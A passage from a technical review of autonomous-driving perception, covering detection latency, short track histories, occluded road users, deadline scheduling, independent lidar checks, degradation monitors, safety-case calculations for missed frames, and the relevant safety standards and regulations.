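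Most accuracy tests do not reward this correction, because they compare a detector's output with the frame it processed, however long the processing took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that does. It plays a video at its normal speed of 30 frames per second and, at every frame, compares the detector's latest finished output with where the objects are now. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives the example of a slow detector whose result for the first frame is compared with the objects' positions in the third, and which never produces a result for the second.

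The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores well if it finds most objects and reports few false ones. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough.

| Set-up | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, accurate detector, video paused while it works | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, video running | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector | 31 ms | 6.0 |
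| Medium detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector, better choice of frames | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Same, with boxes moved forward in time | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Slower detector, boxes moved forward in time | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fast detector kept up with the camera but scored no better than the slow one, because it worked on images shrunk to a fifth of their original width. Moving the boxes forward with a Kalman filter took less than 2 milliseconds and raised the score by 3.7 points. With the filter, a slower, more accurate detector became the better choice.

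Choosing frames better sometimes means leaving the detector idle until the next frame arrives. Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and the detector takes 57 milliseconds to process one. When it finishes the first frame, the newest one is already 24 milliseconds old. If the detector starts on that frame at once, its next result will be 81 milliseconds old when it arrives. If it waits 10 milliseconds for a fresh frame, the result will be 57 milliseconds old.

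In a simulation with unlimited GPUs, the best score was still only 20.3. The score for small objects, which include distant pedestrians, fell from 17.0 on paused video to 4.0. Part of that drop occurs because the test is strict, and a shift of a few pixels can greatly reduce a small box's overlap with the object.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same idea to positions on the road. Their detector ran at only 1.8 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. Each result was about 0.56 seconds old when it appeared and about 1.1 seconds old when the next one replaced it. The detector predicts a short path for each object along with its position. Whenever another module needs the positions, the software uses the elapsed time to work out how far along its path to move each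 object.

This brought the live score to about 80% of the score without delay. On a scale of 0 to 100, the system scored 30.4 when it repeated its last result, 33.1 when it moved objects at constant velocity and 35.3 when it used the predicted paths. Constant velocity therefore provided more than half the gain, and scored about the same as speeding up the model to 3.4 frames per second (33.4).

The 80% is an average over all objects, moving or parked, so it doesn't mean that the car can handle 80% of dangerous situations.

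### Training predictors on short histories

Training a separate prediction model for each history length recovers most of the accuracy lost on short histories, but developers then have to maintain several models. Progressive retrospective learning, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses a single model and fills in the missing past one second at a time. It fills in features, the internal numbers a network uses to summarize a history, so it does not have to reconstruct the missing positions.

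Suppose the model normally uses five seconds of history, but the system has tracked a pedestrian for only one second. An encoder turns that second of history into features. A small network then adjusts them to resemble the features that two seconds of history would have produced. Three more networks repeat this step for three, four and five seconds, and the usual decoder predicts the pedestrian's future path from the final features.

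During training, the full history is available, so each network can learn from the features of the real longer history. Another module, used only in training, reconstructs the missing positions from the adjusted features, which pushes the networks to keep useful information. Zhou and colleagues also cut extra training examples out of each 11-second recording, using the first two, three or four seconds as the history and the next six as the future.

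The table shows the best-of-six average displacement error on Argoverse 2 for the prediction model DeMo, in metres.

| Training method | 1 s of history | 5 s of history |
|---|---|---|
| Full histories only | 0.861 | 0.658 |
| Separate model for each length | 0.675 | 0.658 |
| LaKD, an earlier single-model method | 0.639 | 0.617 |
| One jump to full-length features, no extra examples | 0.663 | 0.635 |
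| Step by step, no extra examples | 0.652 | 0.635 |
| Step by step, with extra examples | 0.617 | 0.596 |

The full method cut the error for short histories by 28% compared with ordinary training. Most of that reduction came simply from including short histories in training. Working step by step instead of in one jump reduced the error by about 1 centimetre, and the extra examples reduced it by another 3.5 centimetres.

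Prediction takes longer when the history is short. On a powerful desktop GPU, it took 0.140 seconds with a full history and 0.268 seconds with one second of history. A car at 40 mph covers 2.3 metres in the extra 0.13 seconds, though Zhou and colleagues consider the increase modest. The delay is longest for road users who have only just appeared, when the car may have the least time to respond.

The experiments removed only the oldest part of each history, so the newest position was always current and there were no gaps. The results therefore do not apply to stale observations or to an object that disappeared for a second and reappeared on the same track. They also do not cover a pedestrian first detected 0.2 seconds ago, because the shortest history tested was one second on Argoverse 2 and half a second on an older dataset.

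### Planning for people the car can't see

When the system stops detecting a pedestrian, the planner can keep the car out of a growing region around the pedestrian's extrapolated position. With the example values from the coasting calculation, a region that contains the pedestrian with 95% probability extends about 0.7 metres either way after half a second and 3.8 metres after two seconds. The region could then cover a whole lane and part of the next, so the car may have to slow down or stop for someone who has already walked away.

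Papais and colleagues show why it is still worth remembering a hidden road user. In one recorded scene, the end-to-end model SparseDrive stopped tracking a road user hidden behind another vehicle and planned a path across that road user's actual course. Their own model, BeyondSight, kept an estimate of its position and planned a path that left the road user more room. This is one example from an open-loop test, so it does not establish how often remembering hidden road users would prevent a crash.

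A car can also prepare for people it has never detected by assuming that someone might be behind each obstruction. It then has to drive slowly enough to stop for them. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives:

```
v_max = √((a·t)² + 2·a·D) − a·t
```

Here D is the distance to the nearest place where someone could step out, t is the total delay and a is the braking rate. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the limit is 12 m/s (27 mph) if that place is 15 metres ahead, 6 m/s at 5 metres and 3.2 m/s at 2 metres. If the car assumed that a child could run out between any two parked cars, it would have to pass a row of them at jogging speed.

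Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same example of a child behind a parked car. They warn that a car will drive too defensively unless it makes some assumption about hidden road users, such as a reasonable limit on their speed. Even with such a limit, a car can still get stuck at a blind junction. If crossing takes four seconds and hidden traffic could arrive at 30 mph, the car needs to see about 54 metres along the side road. If a building blocks that view from the stop line, the car will wait there indefinitely and hold up the traffic behind it, so it has to edge forward until it can see far enough.

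Researchers disagree about how cautiously a car should drive when other vehicles may be hidden. One approach calculates everywhere a hidden vehicle could reach at an assumed maximum speed and keeps the car out of that area. This can guarantee safety if the assumed speed is right, but it often makes the car too cautious. Probabilistic methods produce more natural driving but, as *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) points out, give no such guarantee. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a system that infers hidden vehicles from the behaviour of visible ones. Without such evidence, the system assigns a low probability to a hidden vehicle to avoid driving too cautiously.

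A planner that allows for hidden traffic depends heavily on the maximum speed it assumes for that traffic. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a hidden vehicle approached a junction at 4.2 m/s. A planner that allowed for hidden traffic let the vehicle pass and then drove on, while one that did not kept its speed. However, the first planner assumed that no hidden vehicle could exceed 4.44 m/s (16 km/h), and many real vehicles would be faster than that.

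Contingency planning avoids some of the unnecessary braking. The car makes one plan for an empty road and a fallback in case someone is there, and it follows the first plan only while the fallback remains possible. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tests this idea in a simulation where a car approaches a hill crest and the road beyond is either clear or has a stationary vehicle on it. The planner updates every 0.2 seconds, and its fallback is to brake as hard as possible from the next update. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine a similar fallback with an exploratory plan and set speed limits based on where hypothetical hidden vehicles could go. They tested the method at blind junctions in simulation and with a real vehicle.

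All these planners need information about which parts of the road the car can see. They allow for possible hazards in the hidden parts and normally treat a visible area with no detections as empty. If the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the planner normally won't slow down for that pedestrian.

### Keeping a slow module from holding up the rest

Deadline-aware scheduling limits how long the car waits for a slow module. D3, a system built by Gog and colleagues, sets a deadline for the whole chain of modules and varies it with the scene. It divides the available time among the modules and runs the most accurate version of each that is expected to finish in time.

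If a module still misses its deadline, D3 calls a backup routine within about 0.1 milliseconds. For example, the planner can send its previous path, shifted to the car's current position, while the better calculation continues in the background for use in later cycles. Later modules are notified of the delay and can start with incomplete input or switch to a faster version. After several misses, the system can brake or pull over. In 50 kilometres of simulated driving, these routines reduced the share of cycles that missed the deadline for the whole chain from 0.6% to zero.

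A system can meet every deadline by repeatedly sending an old plan. This backup keeps the car under control briefly, but the old plan contains no new information about the road. Engineers would need to record the age of the data behind each plan as well as whether the plan arrived on time.

Yi and colleagues' system divides the range of possible deadlines into a few modes and switches between them as the car's speed changes. Each mode has a guaranteed time limit for the whole chain.

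Faster middleware and *SWIFT*'s separate fast planner also reduce waiting, but D3 deals directly with the cycles that still run late. D3 requires a lot of engineering because developers have to write several versions of a module, measure how long each one takes and test the combinations. It also chooses its deadline partly from the predicted paths of other road users, so a pedestrian the system has not detected can't make it respond sooner.

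### An independent check that can brake

A second detector can catch some of the objects the main one misses, if it does not fail in the same way. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a much simpler lidar check to Apollo. The check follows each column of laser points outwards from the car and looks for a sudden change in slope. A change of more than 10 degrees means something is sticking up from the road.

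The check does not need to classify the object as a person, a car or a mattress, so it is simple enough for engineers to calculate, from the spacing of the laser beams, how far away it will detect an object of a given height. Bansal and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do this for a neural network. The check applies the brakes if it finds an object that is missing from Apollo's list and that the car could hit before stopping.

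In calculations for a car with simulated lidar, the car could always stop for a stationary obstacle at least 75 centimetres high if it stayed below 17.71 m/s (40 mph). At the assumed braking rate of 7.5 m/s², that speed corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, even though the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

That limit looks slightly too high, because it assumes a computing delay of 10 milliseconds. In the paper's measurements, the lidar check took up to 38 milliseconds to detect obstacles and up to another 10 to decide whether to brake. If the car also has to wait up to 100 milliseconds for the next lidar sweep, the total delay can reach about 0.15 seconds, which lowers the limit to 16.7 m/s.

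In simulation, the researchers removed a stationary vehicle from Apollo's detections and started the car at various speeds and distances. At starting speeds up to 15 m/s, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked immediately. The researchers did not test speeds between 15 m/s and the 17.71 m/s limit, so the simulations do not show how much the extra delay matters.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the check on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. It found 7,402 automatically. After inspecting the other 163 by hand, they attributed them to inaccurate labels or to detections split into two boxes, and concluded that the check had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but they inspected only the apparent failures, so they would not have noticed any errors among the apparent successes. The 7,565 also include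 many repeat counts of the same objects in successive frames.

The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. The check can still brake for the pedestrian, but may do so too late to avoid a collision. It cannot steer around obstacles, and it made the simulated car brake more often even when Apollo was working normally.

It also stops intervening once Apollo detects the object, whatever Apollo then predicts. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among the cases that motivated their work, but a check for missing objects alone would probably not have braked for the pedestrian, because Uber's software had detected her more than five seconds before impact. Volvo's own emergency brake did not depend on what Uber's software had detected.

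### Noticing that the sensors have got worse

A car's safe speed depends on how far its sensors can currently reach. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues say that lidar range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A lidar with a range of 100 metres would reach 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. Under their assumptions about braking and delay, the car could safely drive at about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog. A monitor has to estimate the sensor's current range, because a sensor that is working perfectly may still detect almost nothing in fog.

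The monitor also has to give its warning early enough for the car to slow down. Suppose a car is travelling at 17.9 m/s with the usual delay of 0.4 seconds, and fog cuts its detection range to 20 metres. Its safe speed falls to 14.2 m/s. Braking gently to that speed, at 2 m/s², takes about 1.9 seconds and 30 metres. If the monitor detects the fog only once the car is in it, the car will exceed its safe speed for those 1.9 seconds, or for half a second if it brakes hard. A human driver who has to take over needs even more time, which is why the late warnings in the Tesla investigation matter.

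Checking the list of detected objects is not enough to detect a perception failure. Delcore (2026), in *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, tested two end-to-end driving models under 24 conditions, including bad weather and camera failure. When the cameras failed, one model reported no objects at all, and the other reported objects that did not exist. A planner cannot distinguish the first failure from an empty road using the object list alone.

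Delcore also trained monitors to predict how much poor conditions would increase the risk. Monitors trained on severe conditions worked reliably in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. A developer who collects most training data in light rain may therefore get a monitor that fails in a storm.

*TRIM* (2026) addresses misses that occur while the sensors are working. It checks the activity inside a lidar detector's neural network over several frames for patterns that occur during or just before a miss. On nuScenes, it recognized failures better than an otherwise similar single-frame monitor. Developers can add it without retraining the detector. But its warning that the detector has probably missed something doesn't include the object's position, so the car can do little more than slow down.

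False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of frames, the car will slow down for no reason every 100 seconds on average.

Another option is to run several different perception models and compare their results. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that does this in a zone around the vehicle, excludes results that disagree with the majority, and can switch to a mode with a lower top speed. Majority voting works well for removing false objects, but it is risky when detections are missing, because if two models out of three miss a pedestrian, the vote may discard the one correct detection. For objects in the car's path, it would be safer to slow down whenever any model detects something, though this would also cause more needless braking.

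### When the object was never detected

Projecting tracked objects forward in time, extending a short history and widening the region around a track do not help with an object the system has never detected. Better scheduling helps only if it lets the detector find the object in a newer image or with a more accurate model.

When a van hides a pedestrian, the car can still drive as though someone might be there. If the pedestrian is in plain view and the main detector keeps missing them, the car needs a different detector or a monitor that recognizes the failure. An independent lidar check could detect the person in clear weather, but in dense fog it might fail along with the cameras.

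In principle, a car could use position signals from road users its sensors miss. Zhang, Xu and Fu (2025), in *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents*, predict the paths of pedestrians and vehicles outside the camera's view from positions sent by phones or onboard computers. This only works for people who carry a device that shares its position with the car. They cite satellite positioning errors of 1 to 4 metres. Their method reduces such errors, but if one that large remained, the car could mistake someone standing on the pavement for someone in the lane.

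## What must a safety argument prove about late and missing observations?

A safety case usually sets its target for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. Detector tests measure something different, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a car. To connect the two, engineers need to know how many consecutive misses the rest of the system can handle, and how often runs of that length occur.

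In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a template for this part of the safety case. They apply it to one hazard, in which the automated car has to stop behind a stopped car.

### From a crash to 14 missed frames

The template starts with a hazard to the whole vehicle and traces it back to the pattern of misses that could cause it. The crash probability is then a product of three terms:

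```
P(crash) = P(scenario)
         × P(pattern of misses, given the scenario)
         × P(crash, given the scenario and the pattern)
```

Only the middle term depends directly on the detector, so when developers retrain the detector, as they often do, they can usually update the safety case by measuring the miss rate again.

The automated car in the example travels at up to 40 km/h and uses the lidar detector PointPillars at ten frames per second. It should detect the stopped car early enough to brake gently, at about 2 m/s², and stop four metres short of it. From 40 km/h, it has to start braking about 35 metres away. If detections stop, the tracker keeps the track and the car continues to brake until there have been nine consecutive misses. The tracker then drops the track, and the car may speed up again.

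Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash. In the worst case, it begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the automated car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s, and lasts 0.48 seconds. If the automated car accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and it needs nearly all of that distance to stop at its maximum braking rate of 2.86 m/s². At ten frames per second, the interruption lasts five frames, which brings the total to 14 misses when added to the nine that lose the track.

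Most cars can brake much harder than that and would tolerate a longer interruption. But the count also assumes that the car brakes again as soon as the detector reports the stopped car. If the tracker needs three detections to confirm a new track, as AB3DMOT does, confirmation takes two of the five frames, and 12 misses are enough.

### From missed frames to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues tested the detector on KITTI frames that had a car ahead. It missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0% for these rates.

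Braking gently from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Assuming that each miss is independent of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is:

```
P(14 or more) = sum over m = 14 … 55 of  C(55, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(55 − m)
```

Here p is the miss rate and C(55, m) is the number of ways to choose m frames out of 55. The result is about 1 in 87,000 approaches for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 overall.

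The paper then assumes that intersections are 500 metres apart and that the automated car meets a stopped car at each one. It also assumes that every such pattern of misses ends in a crash. The crash rate is then at most one per 5,000 kilometres. That rate would be unacceptable on a public road, but it is a deliberately cautious upper limit from a worked example.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. The upper limit for these scenes is high because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames to test. If more data had lowered that limit to 6.7% as well, the overall limit would have been about one crash per 43,000 kilometres. Collecting more crowded frames may therefore be the easiest way to strengthen this safety case.

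*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the example with a camera detector. It restates the pattern, in which nine misses lose the track and five more lead to a crash, but leaves it out of the calculation and counts each miss in a single frame as a crash. With a miss rate of 23%, this gives a crash probability of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the 2021 paper. The same conversion to distance would give a crash every 2.2 kilometres.

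The 2021 formula would not have given a better result at that miss rate. A detector that misses 23% of frames at random misses at least 14 of 55 frames in about 40% of approaches. Most of those misses would be scattered, and the tracker would never lose the car. The formula still counts them because Salay and colleagues chose not to require the 14 misses to be consecutive. That choice is cautious, but it makes the formula nearly useless for a weak detector.

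Salvi and colleagues also built a monitor that learns the conditions in which the detector is unreliable, such as on some dark city streets. In a test limited to hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of images, their monitor caught none. A neural-network monitor caught most, but raised unnecessary alarms on 77% of the images.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

Assuming that misses are independent can greatly understate the probability of a long run of misses. Suppose a detector misses an object in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the object in 14 given consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or about 1.3%. An accuracy test that scores frames separately would give the same result in both cases.

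The table shows the calculation for other degrees of persistence. Five misses in a row would be enough to interrupt braking dangerously if the tracker dropped the track immediately, but it would take 14 if the tracker coasted for nine frames first.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average dropout | Five misses in a row | 14 misses in a row | Reduction from coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.05 frames | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 500 billion times |
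| 50% | 2 frames | 0.3% | 0.0006% | 512 times |
| 80% | 5 frames | 2.0% | 0.27% | 7.5 times |
| 90% | 10 frames | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.6 times |
| 100% | whole encounter | 5% | 5% | none |

A run of 14 missed frames can start at many points in a 55-frame approach. With a persistence of 90%, about 6% of approaches would contain such a run. Not all of these approaches would end in a crash, because an interruption does less harm at some distances than at others.

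Some misses probably persist from frame to frame. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect errors in neighbouring frames to be positively correlated. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption holds only for typical cars. If a car has an unusual shape or a surface that reflects laser light poorly, a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it.

A few unusual cars can account for most of the risk. Suppose that for 99% of cars, the detector misses the car in 4% of frames, independently from frame to frame, and that it misses the other 1% of cars in every frame. The average miss rate is still about 5%, but the probability of 14 misses in a row is 1%, nearly all from the unusual cars. Testing more frames of the same few cars would not reveal this. To show with 95% confidence that the detector persistently misses fewer than one car in 1,000, a developer would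 have to test about 3,000 different cars without finding one that it persistently misses.

Evidence from real detectors is mostly indirect. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) followed a car on a highway and found that the detector's confidence was steady at close range but fluctuated beyond 70 metres, sometimes falling to 0.24. With a confidence threshold of 0.4, the car would be detected only intermittently at those distances. In their rainy-night tests, two detectors failed over whole stretches beyond 200 metres. So misses can be brief or persistent, depending partly on distance.

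*PEM* (2023) describes a statistical model that treats detection as a Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object depends on whether the detector missed it in the previous step. A safety case needs this conditional probability, which also varies with the object's position around the car and how much of it is visible. The model learns these probabilities from nuScenes, whose labels are half a second apart, so it may not capture how detection changes over a tenth of a second.

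A developer also needs to know how misses affect the car's driving. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) note that accuracy metrics usually leave out the effect of perception errors on decisions, and they show how to analyse this effect for different kinds of error. Published measurements of how often one miss follows another seem scarce, especially for objects near the car's path, so a developer would have to measure this for its own detector.

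Alternatively, the safety case can assume the worst, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues do, and give the detector no credit for having several chances to detect an object. In one of their examples, the target is less than one collision per million kilometres, with 90% confidence. If obstacles and misses are both half as common as the limits allow, a developer has a good chance of proving this with about 16,000 detection tests and 26,500 kilometres of data on how often obstacles appear. A fleet would have to drive much farther to prove it directly. However, this approach requires the detector to miss fewer than one object in 1,000 in its most reliable frame.

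### Can prediction relax the detection requirement?

A developer may want to argue that the detector does not need to be this reliable because prediction bridges the gaps. There is some support for this. In Gadzhiev and Morochko's experiment, prediction errors rose by only 20% when nine-tenths of the history was missing, and in *ADPerf*'s test on recorded data, dropped frames barely changed the predicted paths. The argument would allow the detector to miss some frames, provided that:

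1. the gaps are short;
2. the object's history survives them;
3. the newest observation is fresh, or the software corrects for its age;
4. the detector has reported the object at least once;
5. the planner takes the growing uncertainty into account.

Detection gaps last longer when one miss makes another more likely. As the table shows, coasting for nine frames makes a dangerous interruption 500 billion times less likely if misses are independent, but only 2.6 times less likely if 90% of misses are followed by another. Coasting therefore helps least when misses persist, which is when it is most needed. The safety case needs a separate distribution of gap lengths for each condition, such as night, rain or crowds.

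An object's history survives a gap in detections only if the tracker keeps the track for longer than the gap and later modules use it. In the tests by Ganiuly and colleagues, the controller treated a car as a new object after it had been missing for more than 0.4 seconds, and crashes followed. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history without any gap. The tracker's settings are therefore part of the evidence. If an update made Salay and colleagues' tracker delete tracks after two misses, the number of misses needed for a crash would fall from 14 to seven. The developer would have to redo the calculation even though the detector had not changed.

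Freshness is the weakest part of the argument. Gadzhiev and Morochko always kept the newest point, but during a gap that point gets older with every frame. The stopped-car example avoids this problem because the car stays where the tracker last placed it. Suppose instead that a moving car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² immediately after its last detection. After nine missed frames, a tracker that assumes constant velocity places it 2.4 metres too far away and overestimates its speed by 5.4 m/s. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups such errors with missed detections because both make a dangerous situation look safe.

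The count of 14 also depends on the requirement that the detector has reported the object at least once, because it applies to an automated car that is already braking for the stopped car when the misses begin. If the detector has not reported the stopped car by the time braking should start, there is no track to coast, and the automated car continues at 11.1 m/s. It needs 21.6 metres to stop at its maximum braking rate, so from about 35 metres away it can wait 1.18 seconds before braking. By the paper's figures, 12 misses are then enough to make a crash unavoidable, or ten if the tracker needs three detections to confirm the track. A safety case therefore needs a separate requirement for how far away the first detection must happen.

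There is little published evidence on whether planners account for a coasting track's uncertainty. In Salay and colleagues' example, whether the car brakes depends only on whether the track exists. A tracker may calculate that a pedestrian could be anywhere within 1.6 metres, but this does not help if the planner uses only the most likely position. A developer can test whether the planner accounts for uncertainty by deleting detections in a closed-loop simulation and checking whether the car slows down as the gap in detections gets longer.

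If all five conditions hold, the developer can reasonably accept more single-frame misses of objects that are already tracked. They do not justify a lower requirement for first detections or long gaps.

### A model of briefly overlooked hazards

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that the chance of overlooking a hazard greatly affects safety, while the delay in noticing an overlooked hazard has a negligible effect. This seems at first to offer stronger support for relying on late detection.

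In their model, a car moves at random among eight states. The states differ in whether the car is driving fast or slowly, whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The rates of moving between states come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the car either detects it immediately or misses it for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state.

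In one set of experiments, the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000. After 9,100 hours of driving, roughly a year without a break, the probability was about 0.1% for a serious accident and about 0.12% for a minor one. Both fell about tenfold when the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000. In the model, an accident is serious if the car was travelling faster than 15 m/s.

The conclusion about delay depends heavily on the assumptions. In three of the five sets of experiments, an accident could not happen while the car was overlooking the hazard. Another set allowed such accidents, but at a very low assumed rate, and the remaining set assumed perfect perception. The experiments also all seem to use the same average delays, so they do not test the effect of longer ones. At 15 m/s, a car travels 12 metres in 0.8 seconds and 43 metres in 2.9 seconds, a difference that would often decide whether it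 can stop in time.

Popov and colleagues say they had to assume many of the values, including how often a late detection leads to an accident, so their study is not evidence that a delay of one or two seconds is harmless. It can show which numbers a developer needs to measure. In the model, for instance, overlooking a hazard causes more serious accidents in fast driving between intersections than at intersections, so they suggest improving perception for fast driving between intersections first.

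### Writing time limits as formal requirements

A requirement such as "the detector must find 80% of pedestrians" does not limit how long a pedestrian can go undetected. Over 100 frames, a detector could miss a pedestrian 20 times in a row and still meet the requirement. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a certain time, can express a requirement that rules out such long gaps.

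The language that Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose for perception is a temporal logic, and a program can check its formulas automatically against recorded output. One of their requirements is that an object that has just appeared must still be there in the next two frames, provided that those frames come within a second. In simplified form:

```
always, for every object A that first appears in frame x:
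    in every later frame f with  f − x ≤ 2  and  time(f) − time(x) ≤ 1 s,
        some object has the same identity as A
```

Another formula requires the system to give each new object a type within one second and not to change it until the object disappears. The output of a camera detector on six KITTI frames broke both rules. For example, the detector relabeled one cyclist as a pedestrian after two frames. Uber's software would have broken the rule about types in Tempe, because it changed the pedestrian's label from "vehicle" to "other" within half a second of detecting her.

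Such a rule may be too strict for a real detector. The relaxed version, which requires the correct type in only four out of five frames, would also work for missed detections. If it applied to every five consecutive frames, it would still rule out two misses in a row. A rule can also allow for slow computing. In one of their examples, the detector's confidence in an object must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below ten frames per second during the first second.

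However, these example formulas apply only once an object appears in the system's output, so the system can satisfy them even if the detector misses a pedestrian entirely. To cover that case, a developer needs recordings in which people have labelled the real pedestrians. The requirement could then be that no labelled pedestrian within 35 metres of the car and near its path goes unreported for more than two consecutive frames. Passing this check would show only that the recorded drives met the requirement, so the developer would still need enough varied recordings to argue that other drives will too.

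### The distance at which detection becomes reliable

A safety case also has to establish how far away an object is when the system first detects it, so it needs a measure in metres. Jiang and colleagues propose one, the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), in a 2026 paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR.

They score each detection by multiplying the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true box, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. For each distance, they estimate the average score and how much it varies. The PCD is the greatest distance at which the score is likely enough to exceed a chosen threshold:

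```
PCD = the largest distance x at which  P(score at x > y) > p
```

Suppose a detector's scores at 50 metres are normally distributed, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then 69% of them exceed 0.5, so the detector passes at that distance if p is 0.5 but fails if p is 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 98% of the scores would exceed 0.5, and the detector would pass at either value of p. A detector whose scores vary less can therefore have a longer PCD than another with the same average score.

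Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on a track in Virginia, using a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of up to 250 metres. They compared the models by their PCD, averaged over many combinations of thresholds. In 11 of 16 experiments, the ranking broadly agreed with standard accuracy scores. On a rainy night, however, the detector GLIP had an average PCD of 37 metres for the car and DyHead had 22 metres, although DyHead had the higher average precision.

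The distances for pedestrians were much shorter. In clear daylight, the best model that outlined objects had an average PCD of 24 metres for the dummy, compared with 107 metres for the car. A car braking hard from 40 mph needs 22.9 metres to stop, so 24 metres would leave almost no time to react. The comparison is rough because the researchers used general-purpose models without retraining them and averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The dummy, however, wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see.

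The definition of PCD has two weaknesses for a safety case. It takes the largest distance at which the detector passes, even if the detector fails at some shorter distance, and it does not record how long the misses last. If a detector passes with p = 0.9, the other 10% of frames could be scattered or form one long gap. The PCD could therefore support the requirement for first detection, but a developer would need a separate test for gaps.

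### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism has to detect the fault and bring the car to a safe state within that interval. For example, if a lidar fault stopped all detections in the stopped-car scenario, the interval would be about 1.4 seconds in the worst case, made up of 0.9 seconds of coasting and 0.5 seconds without braking.

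If a neural network has no fault in this sense but fails to recognize a pedestrian, the failure falls under ISO 21448. Vaicenavicius and colleagues explain that this standard covers safety problems of automated driving that ISO 26262 does not address. They say both standards require a quantitative assessment that expected harm stays below an acceptable level. Popov and colleagues consider hardware errors much less important than other causes, such as a badly trained perception network, so most work on missed detections probably belongs under ISO 21448.

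Late frames can fall under either standard. A frame may be late because a processor is failing, or because the street is crowded and the computer, working as designed, needs more time. The developer has to make sure that one of the two analyses covers delays on crowded streets, since each team could assume the other has covered them.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no general limit on response time or missed frames. The developer has to choose the limits and justify them.

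UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, does contain numbers. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision meets this condition:

```
time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s
```

Here v_rel is the speed at which the gap is closing. The first term is the time needed for braking at 6 m/s², as in the formula for the longest tolerable delay, and the remaining 0.35 seconds is for the response. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In the tightest case, the system therefore has 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and full braking, or about ten frames at ten per second. If the detector missed the first five frames, about half a second would remain for processing, tracking, planning and the brakes.

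The regulation does not specify how the manufacturer should divide that time. More recently drafted UN rules, which cover automated driving in general, rely more heavily on the manufacturer's own safety case, where an argument about missed frames would have to appear.
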